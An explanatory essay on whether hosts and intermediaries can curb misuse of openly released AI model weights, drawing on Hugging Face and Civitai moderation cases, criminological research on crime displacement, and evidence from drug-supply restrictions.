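# Do Distribution Controls Work for Openly Released AI Models?

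## What can be controlled once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Once a company publishes the weights, it gives up the ability to refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, which it would have kept by holding them privately. It cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest skills can alter a copy so that it stops declining harmful requests.

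Most people get models through a fairly small number of websites, hosted tools and app stores rather than straight from the developer, and each of these intermediaries can refuse to pass a model on. A distribution control is any rule that an intermediary applies at that point. Hosts already use these controls against malicious software, hate speech and sexual deepfakes (synthetic sexual images of real people, made without their consent), and some lawmakers want to make them compulsory. People disagree about whether the controls reduce misuse or only move it elsewhere.

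### From developer to user

The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image model, were released in the usual way, on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where users upload and download models). The developer could have kept the weights private or sent them only to approved people, and Hugging Face could have declined to host them.

Some users then trained the model further for particular purposes, producing versions called fine-tunes. Others made adapters (also known as LoRAs), small add-on files that change what a model produces, for instance so that it depicts a specific person. Users uploaded many of these files to Civitai, a site for image models that opened in late 2022. Civitai can refuse to host an adapter, but it can't control the base model, which the user may already have.

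Another group of intermediaries converts models into smaller files or other formats so that they run on ordinary computers. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that three such repackagers accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. The original developer often has little part in this. Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 copies of its models in one popular format, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). A repackager can decline to convert a model, and Hugging Face can decline to host the result, but neither can stop someone else from converting it.

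Many users never download the model file. With hosted inference, a company such as Replicate runs the model on its servers, and the user types a request into a web page. The company can reject the request or check the picture before sending it to the user. If it rents those servers from a cloud firm, that firm could also refuse service. When users reach the model through a phone app, Apple or Google can remove the app from its store. Once a user has the file on their own disk, no one else can block their requests.

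Those who handle a model early in its distribution reach the most people but know the least about how it is used. Hugging Face, for example, lets people download a model and normally learns nothing about the pictures they make with it. The operator of a hosted tool handles every request from its own customers, but none from people who run the model elsewhere.

### The controls in use

| Control | What the host or developer does | What a determined user can still do |
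|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the file or blocks access to it | Find a copy elsewhere, or use one saved earlier |
| Gating | Requires a login, accepted terms, contact details or approval before download | Give false details, or get the file from someone who passed |
| Hiding | Keeps the model out of search results and front pages | Follow a direct link |
| Licence terms | Forbids certain uses by contract | Ignore the contract |
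| Automated scanning | Runs software over files, descriptions or sample images | Use a coded name and an innocent description |
| Account ban | Closes the uploader's account | Open another |
| Store delisting | Drops an app from a phone's app store | Use the same tool on a website |

Gates on model downloads vary in strictness. Hugging Face lets uploaders require contact details before a download, but Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, note that hubs did not verify those details and suggest that the step might be "friction theatre". For Llama 2, Hugging Face and Meta limited downloads to people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta. Gated models made up only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, according to data from Longpre and colleagues.

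A different weakness of licences is that somebody has to decide when a user has broken one. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently generated singing in Xi Jinping's voice. Staff cited the licence of an upstream voice-conversion project, whose developers had prohibited "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale observe that the model could equally have been used for satire that many countries would consider legitimate. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) also doubt that such terms offer much protection, and warn that use restrictions can shield publishers from liability without doing much to reduce harm.

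Hugging Face's partner Protect AI scans uploaded models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Scanning protects the person who downloads a model but not a third person whose face the model can reproduce, because a file free of malicious code can still do that.

### GPT-4chan and the policy that followed

Hugging Face faced this problem before it had rules for handling it. In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, further trained the open language model GPT-J on over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The resulting bot posted more than 30,000 times on the same board. Kilcher also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in the browser.

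Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed a compromise in which the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and the one-click deployment. Only people with technical skills would then keep access. The staff eventually blocked access completely. According to Gorwa and Veale, an employee explained that the company could not find a licence or gate to "ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes".

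Hugging Face introduced a content policy in August 2022 and a fuller one in June 2023. Under the fuller policy, staff consider where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The current text is dated 10 April 2025, and the monitoring service ConductAtlas, which archives it as *Hugging Face Content Policy*, had recorded no change by October 2026. The policy prohibits all sexual content involving minors, as well as sexual content made without the consent of those shown. In the archived text, clear violations are "subject to immediate action". Hugging Face may also restrict other material case by case. It can remove a file, disable access to it, or suspend or close the uploader's account. One clause, which the archive labels as a duty on Australian users, requires uploaders to reduce in advance the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation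 material or pro-terror material.

Anyone can report a model, but under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion, which also shows other visitors where the offending file is.

A strict written policy does not guarantee strict enforcement. The news site Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that Hugging Face hosted dozens of models with explicit file names for making pornographic images of female celebrities. A simple search of file names would have found them, so Hugging Face failed for lack of effort, and the case is weak evidence about what a host could achieve if it tried.

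### Why a model is hard to judge

Other cases would remain hard even for a diligent host. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both content and an open-ended tool, and that the usual methods of moderating websites suit neither well.

A model's content comes from its training. Models memorise some of their training data; researchers found that GPT-J, the base of GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Models can also recombine information, for example by combining scattered facts into one person's biography or imitating a voice saying words that its owner never spoke. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a file of weights shows only numbers, and the model's content appears when somebody gives it the right prompt.

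A host that restricts tools has to decide what kind of use to judge them by. It can go by the intended use, inferred from the title and description, wait for reports of actual misuse, or try to predict likely misuse from what the model can do. Intended use is by far the easiest to check, but the uploader writes the description. On Civitai, some users hid their purpose behind coded labels, and in 2023 a human moderator seems to have reviewed models of real people only if the uploader had tagged them as such. The developers of an early face-swapping program on GitHub, a site for sharing software, said it was not for "inappropriate content". Some of them contributed to the program through anonymous accounts created for that work.

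GitHub now bans projects designed or promoted for making sexual images of people without their consent. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, staff look at a project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. Reviewing context is a sensible way to deal with misleading descriptions, but it works best on special-purpose tools. A general image model has many legitimate uses, and a user can add the harmful capability at home with an adapter and some photographs.

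Removing material because it might be misused can also block legitimate uses. In 2021 GitHub removed demonstration code for a set of flaws in Microsoft's email server, which hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers objected because publishing such code after a fix is released is normal practice and helps defenders test their systems. GitHub then adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malicious software. A hub that removed every model with a conceivable harmful use would face the same objection many times a day.

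### How concentrated the traffic is

The practical case for distribution controls is that a few places and files account for most downloads. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models. These were roughly 0.15% of the 1.88 million models then on Hugging Face, and they made up 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report on open source (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, which looks like a misreading of that method. According to theCUBE Research, the site had 2.96 million public models by August 2026, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 models, which a company could review.

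The most-downloaded models are mostly not the ones that worry people. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ranked first, with 255 million downloads, in the July 2026 snapshot examined in Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. It is a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines, and much of the traffic to small models like it comes from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. An adapter that depicts one private individual would be among the 85.6% of models, about 2.5 million, with fewer than 200 all-time downloads. Download counts are also a poor measure of harm in such a case, since one person with one copy can make thousands of images.

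Concentration therefore helps with control over popular base models, but much less with the small files that adapt them to a victim. The counts also leave out other channels. *The ATOM Report*, a 2026 study of open language models, notes that substantial traffic can go through other hubs such as ModelScope, and that a cloud company may download a model once and then serve it to any number of customers. It nevertheless finds similar trends in the other available usage data.

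### Two opposed expectations

Some people expect small obstacles to stop a large share of misusers. On this view, most misuse is casual, by people who see a button and press it out of curiosity or anger. Without the button, many of them will not learn to install software, find a working copy of the model and get it to run. Delangue's first proposal for GPT-4chan makes sense only if something like this is true. Civitai's early growth also fits this view. Many of the same base models were available on Hugging Face, but Civitai showed large sample pictures beside each one and was easier to use. By August 2023 it had an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month, apparently more than Hugging Face. If convenience attracts that many people, losing it should deter some of them. However, the traffic figures do not measure how many of those visitors had harmful aims.

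Others expect copying to make removal futile, and past cases support them. Meta at first gave its LLaMA model only to researchers, but someone soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central host. The creator of DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it within days. Others rebuilt it, and although GitHub removed several versions, Gorwa and Veale still found copies there in late 2023. When Civitai banned models of real people, its users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* documents. Announcing a removal may even prompt people to save files they would otherwise have left alone.

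The first expectation is about how many people keep using the model, and the second is about whether the file survives. A model can survive on a dozen mirrors (copies at other addresses) while most of its former users lose interest, or it can disappear from every well-known site while a few persistent abusers carry on as before. Reporters can find a mirror and count the files on it, but the people who stopped using the model are much harder to count.

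## How can a real reduction be told apart from displacement?

In criminology, displacement occurs when offenders respond to a control by continuing to offend in some other way. Criminologists study it because police who clear a drug market from one street corner need to know whether the dealers have moved to another.

Displacement can take several forms. Someone who can no longer download an adapter of a particular actress might find it on another hub (displacement by place) or get it from a stranger in a chat group (by source). They might switch to a face-swapping program (by product), or collect photographs and train an adapter themselves (by method). They might wait until the host stops enforcing its rule, or download the file before the rule takes effect if the host announced it in advance (by time).

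A control can also reduce misuse in places it doesn't cover. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) calls this diffusion of benefits and gives two reasons for it. Offenders don't know how far a new measure reaches, so they avoid nearby targets as well, and they overestimate how much the measure has reduced the rewards of the crime. One hub's ban would have this effect if uploaders wrongly assumed that other hubs had adopted it too.

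### How often crime moves

In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, for example with better security at cash machines. Many evaluations tested for more than one kind of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* lists 572 tests from the review, of which 146 (26%) showed signs of displacement and 152 (27%) signs of diffusion.

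Almost half of those tests looked only at whether crime moved to another place. Crime moved in 23% of them, and benefits spread to other places in 37%. Researchers tested for a change of timing only 31 times and found one in 36% of those tests. They tested for a change of method 49 times and found one in 22%. The overall figure therefore mainly reflects movement between places, and there is much less evidence about the changes of tool and method that matter most for AI models.

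These percentages show how often displacement appeared, but not how large it was. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the displacement with the size of the reduction in 13 studies. When crime moved to other places, the amount displaced tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measures were still worthwhile on average.

A later review, CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, covered studies published up to March 2021 and found some form of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%). This is higher than the older figure of 26%, probably partly because CREST counted studies and the older review counted individual tests. A study with five tests and one positive result counts as one out of one in CREST's figure but one out of five in the older one. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it (91%), but that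 figure may be inflated because researchers may be more likely to report on diffusion when they find it. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than a single crime hot spot, concluded that displacement was not common.

The reviews are good evidence against the claim that crime always moves, but weaker evidence about the internet. Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, so displacement becomes less likely with distance from the original site. A burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood, whereas a person looking for a deleted adapter may only have to follow a link. Researchers can also miss displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that offenders may move to areas that supply no data or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. The online equivalent is moving to private chat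 groups or home computers.

### Calculating the net effect

Two formulas separate the reduction from the movement:

**D = rise elsewhere above the expected level ÷ fall at the controlled channel below the expected level**

**Net reduction = fall at the controlled channel × (1 − D)**

D is the displacement rate, and the expected level is the amount of misuse that would have occurred without the control. If D is zero, no misuse moved. If D is 100%, the control only moved misuse elsewhere, and if D is higher than that, the control increased total misuse. A negative D means misuse fell elsewhere too, which is called diffusion of benefits.

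Suppose people misuse models from one hub 10,000 times a month, and this number would stay level without a new control. The hub introduces a control, and the number falls by 8,000. Misuse through all other channels rises by 5,000, but it was already growing and would have risen by 2,000 anyway.

| Monthly misuses | Before | Expected without the control | Observed with the control | Effect of the control |
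|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hub | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | −8,000 |
| Other channels | 6,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 | +3,000 |
| Total | 16,000 | 18,000 | 13,000 | −5,000 |

The control caused a rise of 3,000 elsewhere, so D is 3,000 ÷ 8,000, or 37.5%. The net reduction is 8,000 × 0.625, or 5,000 misuses a month. Someone who ignored the prior trend would attribute the whole rise of 5,000 to the control, calculate D as 62.5% and report a net reduction of 3,000.

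The hub's own trend matters just as much. If misuse there would have dropped to 9,000 without the control, the control reduced it by only 7,000. With the same rise elsewhere, D would be 43% and the net reduction would be 4,000.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing works through the same arithmetic with real figures from a project to cut crime in rental housing in Lancashire, England. Crimes in the target area fell from 207 to 110, while those in a comparison area rose slightly, from 308 to 318. If the target area had followed the comparison area's trend, it would have had about 214 crimes, so the project prevented about 104 there. Crimes in a neighbouring area fell from 178 to 157 instead of rising to about 184 on the same trend, so the project prevented about 27 more there. D was roughly −26%. The net reduction was about 131 crimes, and an evaluation of the target area alone would have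 missed about a fifth of it.

Even when a rise exceeds the expected level, the same offenders may not be responsible. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed it had moved to another drug market. Closer inspection showed that the other market was smaller and sold heroin, and none of the marijuana dealers had appeared there. The nearest equivalent for models would be to follow particular accounts from one hub to another, though this would miss people who change their usernames.

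### Why an obstacle stops some people and not others

*Policies To Achieve Discrimination on the Effective Price of Heroin* (Moore, 1973) defines the drug's effective price as a combination of its dollar price, its purity, the toxicity of anything mixed into it, the time it takes to get, and the threat of robbery or arrest. For an AI model, the effective price includes any subscription fee, the hours spent looking for a working copy, and the skill needed to install it. It also includes the risk that the file contains malicious software, doubt about whether a renamed file is the right one, and the chance of getting caught.

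People misuse a model when the result is worth more to them than the money and effort it takes. Suppose a nudify site, which turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, closes, and making such a picture now takes three more hours of work. A teenager acting on impulse will probably not spend the extra three hours, but someone who sells these pictures will, because a few sales make up for the added work.

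The obstacle is also smaller for experienced users. Someone who already runs image models at home may need ten minutes where a beginner needs three hours. Moore made the same distinction between new and experienced heroin users, and asked how policy could raise the effective price for new users in particular. One factor he identified was how far experienced users could act as brokers for new ones. Online, a single skilled user can be a broker for thousands of people by putting a banned model behind a simple chat bot, which makes the model easy for all of them to use again.

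Some evidence suggests that casual users give up easily. In *An Analytic View of Drug Control Policies*, the text of a 1978 speech, Moore (1990) noted that in virtually all studies of how people start using heroin, nobody had searched for a first dose. Perhaps people who have to look hard don't bother, though Moore did not find the evidence entirely persuasive. After street closures and intensive policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, many had done the work only because it was an easy way to make money, and gave it up when it became harder.

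According to Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's 1986 "risks and prices" theory, pressure on drug dealers raises prices for buyers because dealers charge more to compensate for the risk of prison or violence. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) estimate that compensation for those two risks made up 57% of the cost of cocaine in 1990, while the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1%.

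Later events did not fit the theory well. Between 1985 and 2005, a US cocaine seller's risk of prison plausibly rose more than fivefold, yet the price of cocaine fell by three quarters. Caulkins and Reuter still think that a ban with modest enforcement keeps prices far above legal-market levels, but they now think that tougher enforcement adds little once a mass market exists. If the same is true of AI models, a hub would gain more by introducing a basic control than by tightening a strict one.

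The comparison with drugs has limits. Many uploaders share adapters for free and so have no price to raise, though operators of paid nudify sites do. A heroin user also faces the expense and difficulty of buying again for every dose, while someone who downloads a model has to obtain it only once and can then use the file indefinitely. Obstacles should therefore have a more lasting effect on people who depend on hosted tools, who must find a new one whenever theirs shuts down.

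### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe the expected levels in the formulas, so researchers have to estimate them. They commonly use one of three methods.

An interrupted time series compares a channel with its own past. The researcher fits a trend to, say, two years of monthly figures from before the control, extends it past the date the control began, and measures the gap between the trend and the actual figures. This assumes that the trend would have continued without the control and that nothing else affecting misuse changed at the same time. That is a demanding assumption for AI, where the release of a better image model could raise misuse on every channel in the same month.

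With difference-in-differences, the researcher also follows a comparison group that the control does not cover, and subtracts its change from the change in the controlled group. This removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a new image model. The main assumption is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the control, which economists call parallel trends. The groups need not start at the same level. The researcher must also assume that people did not react before the control began. If users rush to download files after hearing of a coming ban, the "before" figure will be too high and the later fall will look too large.

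Synthetic control helps when no single comparison group is similar enough. Researchers weight several unaffected groups so that their combined figures closely match those of the affected group before the control began. They then use the weighted mix to estimate what would have happened without the control. This works only if the match would have lasted and the control didn't affect the groups in the mix. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used other kinds of pornography on the same forums to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect.

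Displacement can especially distort the two methods that use comparison groups, because the obvious comparison for a hub is a rival hub, and its users are likely to move there. Suppose all 3,000 displaced misuses in the invented example went to one rival, where misuse would otherwise have stayed level. A researcher who used this rival as the comparison group would add its rise of 3,000 to the first hub's fall of 8,000 and report a reduction of 11,000. That is more than twice the true net reduction of 5,000, and more misuse than the first hub ever had.

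*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that this error always runs in the opposite direction to the effect on the comparison group. Displacement therefore makes a control look better than it was, and diffusion makes it look worse. Butts gives the example of Empowerment Zones, a US programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with places whose applications had failed, which were typically far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko compared them with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Both findings could be correct for the places they compared if the zones also helped the areas next door.

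Butts proposes deciding how far the effects could plausibly reach and treating everything within that distance as affected. Miles don't measure distance online, so a researcher could instead look for activity that follows the same general trends but would not attract displaced users, such as downloads of adapters for landscapes or cartoon styles. The researcher should then forecast the rival hub's activity separately, using that hub's own past, and count any unexpected rise as displacement. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) likewise treats the average effect on the uncontrolled group as a separate quantity to estimate.

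The effect of a ban is also harder to measure when hosts act together. If two hubs ban the same adapters in the same month, users cannot move from one to the other to get them, so the results will not show what either ban would have done alone. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) calls this problem within-treated interference. It matters for policy because a law that binds every large host could work better than the record of individual bans suggests.

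Where researchers look for displaced misuse also affects whether they find it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* warns that they may miss the movement if they search too small an area, and may be unable to distinguish it from ordinary changes if they search too large an area. Three thousand extra downloads would be obvious on a small forum but not in Hugging Face's total. The guide also recommends measuring for as long as possible, though most evaluations of crime prevention cover less than two years. Even determined offenders need time to learn new methods, so researchers who measure too early can mistake a pause for a lasting reduction.

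### What to count

The number of files removed is the weakest measure of success. It shows that the host did some work, but the same files may be available elsewhere. A host can also raise the number by letting more banned files onto the site before deleting them.

The number of files still reachable is a somewhat better measure because it accounts for mirrors and repeat uploads, but it counts a file that nobody opens the same as one that thousands of people use. Download counts are closer to actual behaviour, though they include automated traffic and leave out use through hosted tools.

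The number of harmful outputs, such as sexual deepfakes made or posted, is a stronger measure because it measures misuse directly. But researchers can usually count only what people post in public, so a move into private groups can look like a reduction.

The strongest measure is how many people are harmed and how badly. A survey asking a representative sample of teenagers whether anyone has made a fake nude of them would pick up cases from every channel, including ones the researchers had never heard of, so the total would already include displaced harm. But such surveys are slow, they miss some victims who never learn of the images, and a change in the total is hard to trace to one hub's decision. Reports to the police or helplines are quicker to collect, but they can rise simply because more victims know where to report.

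Counting victims also helps because displaced misuse may do more or less harm than the misuse it replaces, which the formulas don't account for. A person who leaves a hosted tool for a cruder program may produce less convincing images, while one who switches to a model on their own computer leaves no operator's records for the police. CREST recommends comparing the harm a measure causes with the harm it prevents, and notes that few studies report this. In the invented example, the control prevents 8,000 misuses at the hub and causes 3,000 elsewhere, so it would do net harm only if the displaced misuses were, on average, more than about 2.7 times as harmful as those prevented.

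## What happened when the supply of drugs was restricted?

Researchers who study drug restrictions can often count harm directly, even when people switch to another source, because hospitals treat overdoses and coroners record deaths whether the drug came from a pharmacy, a dealer or a website. Governments and companies have intervened at many points in the supply chain, from chemical suppliers to the pharmacy counter. Some of these restrictions halved hospital admissions for a time, but at least one seems to have increased deaths.

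### Cutting off a chemical supplier

Producers of methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, need chemicals called precursors. The most important in the 1990s were ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Making these two chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so illegal laboratories relied on supplies diverted from legal trade.

In 1995 US authorities closed a company that was diverting chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

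Few users seem to have switched to other drugs. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, and those for alcohol rose slightly, according to *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of research on precursor controls.

The shortage was brief. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Price alone would therefore understate how long the effect lasted.

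A temporary fall can still prevent a lot of harm. If hospital admissions dropped by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the closure prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which some people had blamed on the drug.

### Limits at the pharmacy counter

Producers had long adapted to precursor laws. A 1988 federal law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder, so producers turned to tablets. Congress restricted some tablets in 1993 and tightened the rules in 1996 and 2000, but the last two laws exempted medicines sold in blister packs. By the early 2000s many American laboratories were using ordinary cold remedies. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) trace this history in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* and then test the effects of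 the laws that came next.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted shop sales of these remedies. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the packets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required buyers to show identification, and 24 states made shops keep a log of purchasers. These rules were similar to gating on a model hub, except that a shop assistant looked at each buyer's identification.

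Because states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. The closures were concentrated among smaller laboratories, so production capacity fell less, by about 26%. The true fall in laboratories may have been somewhat larger, because police used some of the shops' logs to find those that remained.

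Consumption did not fall when production fell. The estimated change in positive workplace drug tests was essentially zero, and the margin of error excluded a change as large as 10%. Hospital drug tests and drug arrests also showed no clear change. The price stayed close to its earlier average of $49 a gram, and purity either rose slightly or stayed the same.

The likely reason is that the laws covered too little of the supply. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that domestic laboratories with a capacity of less than ten pounds per batch supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. More than half probably came from Mexico, where large producers did not need American pharmacies. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine that officers seized at the south-western border rose by 19%.

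Several national chains planned to apply the limits in every state from about August 2005, whatever the local law. That could have hidden an effect by making the comparison states more like the regulated ones. Dobkin and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 22 states that had acted earlier, and again found fewer laboratories but no fall in use.

A later study by Freylejer and Orr (2023), which Giommoni and colleagues summarise, estimated that the state laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that extra imports from Mexico prevented 62% to 83% of the price rise this would have caused. They still found that prices rose by 30% to 55%, with the larger rises far from the border. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise, so it remains unclear whether buyers paid more.

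The laws clearly reduced the number of laboratories, which was valuable because these laboratories produce toxic waste. But the number of laboratories, like the number of files a hub deletes, is a poor measure of how many people still get what they are looking for.

### A wider set of chemical controls

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor controls, most of them American. They classed 14 of the controls as effective and 23 as ineffective. The table gives some of the results.

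| Control | Drug | Measured change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on chemical wholesalers, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| The same controls | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| US rule on chemical mixtures, 2005 | Heroin | None found | – |
| US rule on sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Price up 100%, use in the past year down 32% | Little or no recovery after 5 to 8 years |
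| Closure of a Mexican drug company, 2007 | Methamphetamine | US use in the past month down 45% | Partial recovery by 2013, still lower in 2014 |

The effective controls removed an ingredient that producers needed and could not quickly replace. The 2005 rule on mixtures failed because heroin producers mostly used the pure chemical, which the 1989 law already covered. The rule may have prevented producers from switching to mixtures later, but that benefit would not appear in the figures.

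Other controls failed because producers bought their chemicals elsewhere. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, the trade apparently shifted to more organised groups that got precursors from neighbouring countries, and neither arrests nor hospital cases fell. After Canada introduced controls in 2003, methamphetamine in the United States became purer, and Mexican producers seem to have replaced the lost supply there.

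The largest effects in the table call for some caution. Of the 26 studies, 24 were interrupted time series, and seven had a high risk that something else changed at the same time. Mexico introduced so many measures between 2005 and 2008 that it is hard to attribute the whole fall to any one of them. Giommoni and colleagues want more evidence on the sodium permanganate rule. The world's cocaine comes from South America, so if a US rule disrupted production there, other countries should have had a similar shortage.

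### Smaller packs and impulsive overdoses

Some modest restrictions have worked even though the product remained on sale everywhere. In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen), a common painkiller, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops to reduce deaths and liver damage from overdoses. People could still buy the drug without a prescription, and nothing prevented them from buying it again.

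Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, used an interrupted time series to study paracetamol deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009. They counted suicides and deaths where the coroner could not establish intent. After pack sizes were reduced, there were on average 17 fewer deaths every three months than the earlier trend predicted, a reduction of 43%, or 765 deaths over eleven and a quarter years. On the more cautious assumption that deaths would have stopped rising anyway, the reduction was 35%.

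Such a small obstacle can save lives because many overdoses are impulsive. People often take whatever is in the house, and smaller packs leave less there. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) describes interviews with 60 hospital patients who had taken overdoses. Most had used paracetamol because it was readily available.

Overdoses became smaller but no less frequent. Oxford hospitals saw an average of 567 non-fatal paracetamol cases a year before the change and 602 afterwards. *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, an earlier study by Hawton's team, found that large paracetamol overdoses fell by 20% in the second and third years. Overdoses of ibuprofen, another painkiller, rose, but with little or no effect on deaths. Anyone who switched to ibuprofen was switching to a less dangerous drug, so displacement did not cancel the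 benefit.

Not everyone accepts that the smaller packs caused the fall in deaths. Morgan and colleagues (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that deaths fell from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the change to 154 a year in the six years after it, but they found little evidence that the rules were responsible. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, remark that readers might understandably find this puzzling. The main difficulty in crediting the rules is that deaths from other kinds of poisoning were falling too.

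Hawton and colleagues tested this objection by looking at deaths from other drugs. These fell by 25%, but without the sudden drop seen for paracetamol in late 1998, and adjusting for them hardly changed the estimate. The team also repeated the analysis from January 1998, when manufacturers began to change their packs, nine months before the law required it. With that starting point, paracetamol deaths still fell over the following years, but there was no sudden drop. Researchers in Scotland, where the same law applied, found no effect on deaths.

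The smaller packs probably saved lives, since a general decline in suicide would not explain why overdoses became smaller. The 43% figure is much less certain, partly because hospitals were also getting better at treating liver failure.

Ireland's experience suggests that stricter limits may add little. Its 2001 rules limited packs to 24 tablets in pharmacies and 12 elsewhere, and purchases to one pack. Gunnell and colleagues found no major difference in the size of overdoses between the two countries, because people in Ireland generally took tablets from more packs. Irish shops may have enforced the one-pack rule loosely, in which case the result reflects weak enforcement more than the ineffectiveness of smaller packs.

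Pack limits are also unlikely to reduce repeat poisonings, according to an Australian study, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*. The study supports smaller packs to reduce impulsive overdoses, but recommends better aftercare for people who harm themselves repeatedly.

### From OxyContin to heroin

OxyContin is a strong prescription painkiller and, like heroin, an opioid. Many people misused it by crushing the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer replaced it in the United States with a version that was much harder to crush. Patients could still take the new pills as prescribed, so this was a rare restriction that affected almost only misuse.

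All states got the new pill at the same time, so there was no state without it to use as a comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse had been most common, as we would expect if the new pill drove people to heroin. An earlier version of the paper attributed a substantial share of the sharp rise in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pill.

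*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths rose faster in places where heroin had already been easier to get. For each opioid death that the new pill prevented, there was one additional heroin death, so D in the displacement formula was 100% and the net reduction in deaths was zero.

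The longer-term results were worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the areas most exposed to the change later had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. They conclude that the move to illegal markets raised the overall overdose rate, so D eventually exceeded 100%. A plausible reason is that drugs bought from a dealer, unlike pharmacy pills, don't come in known doses.

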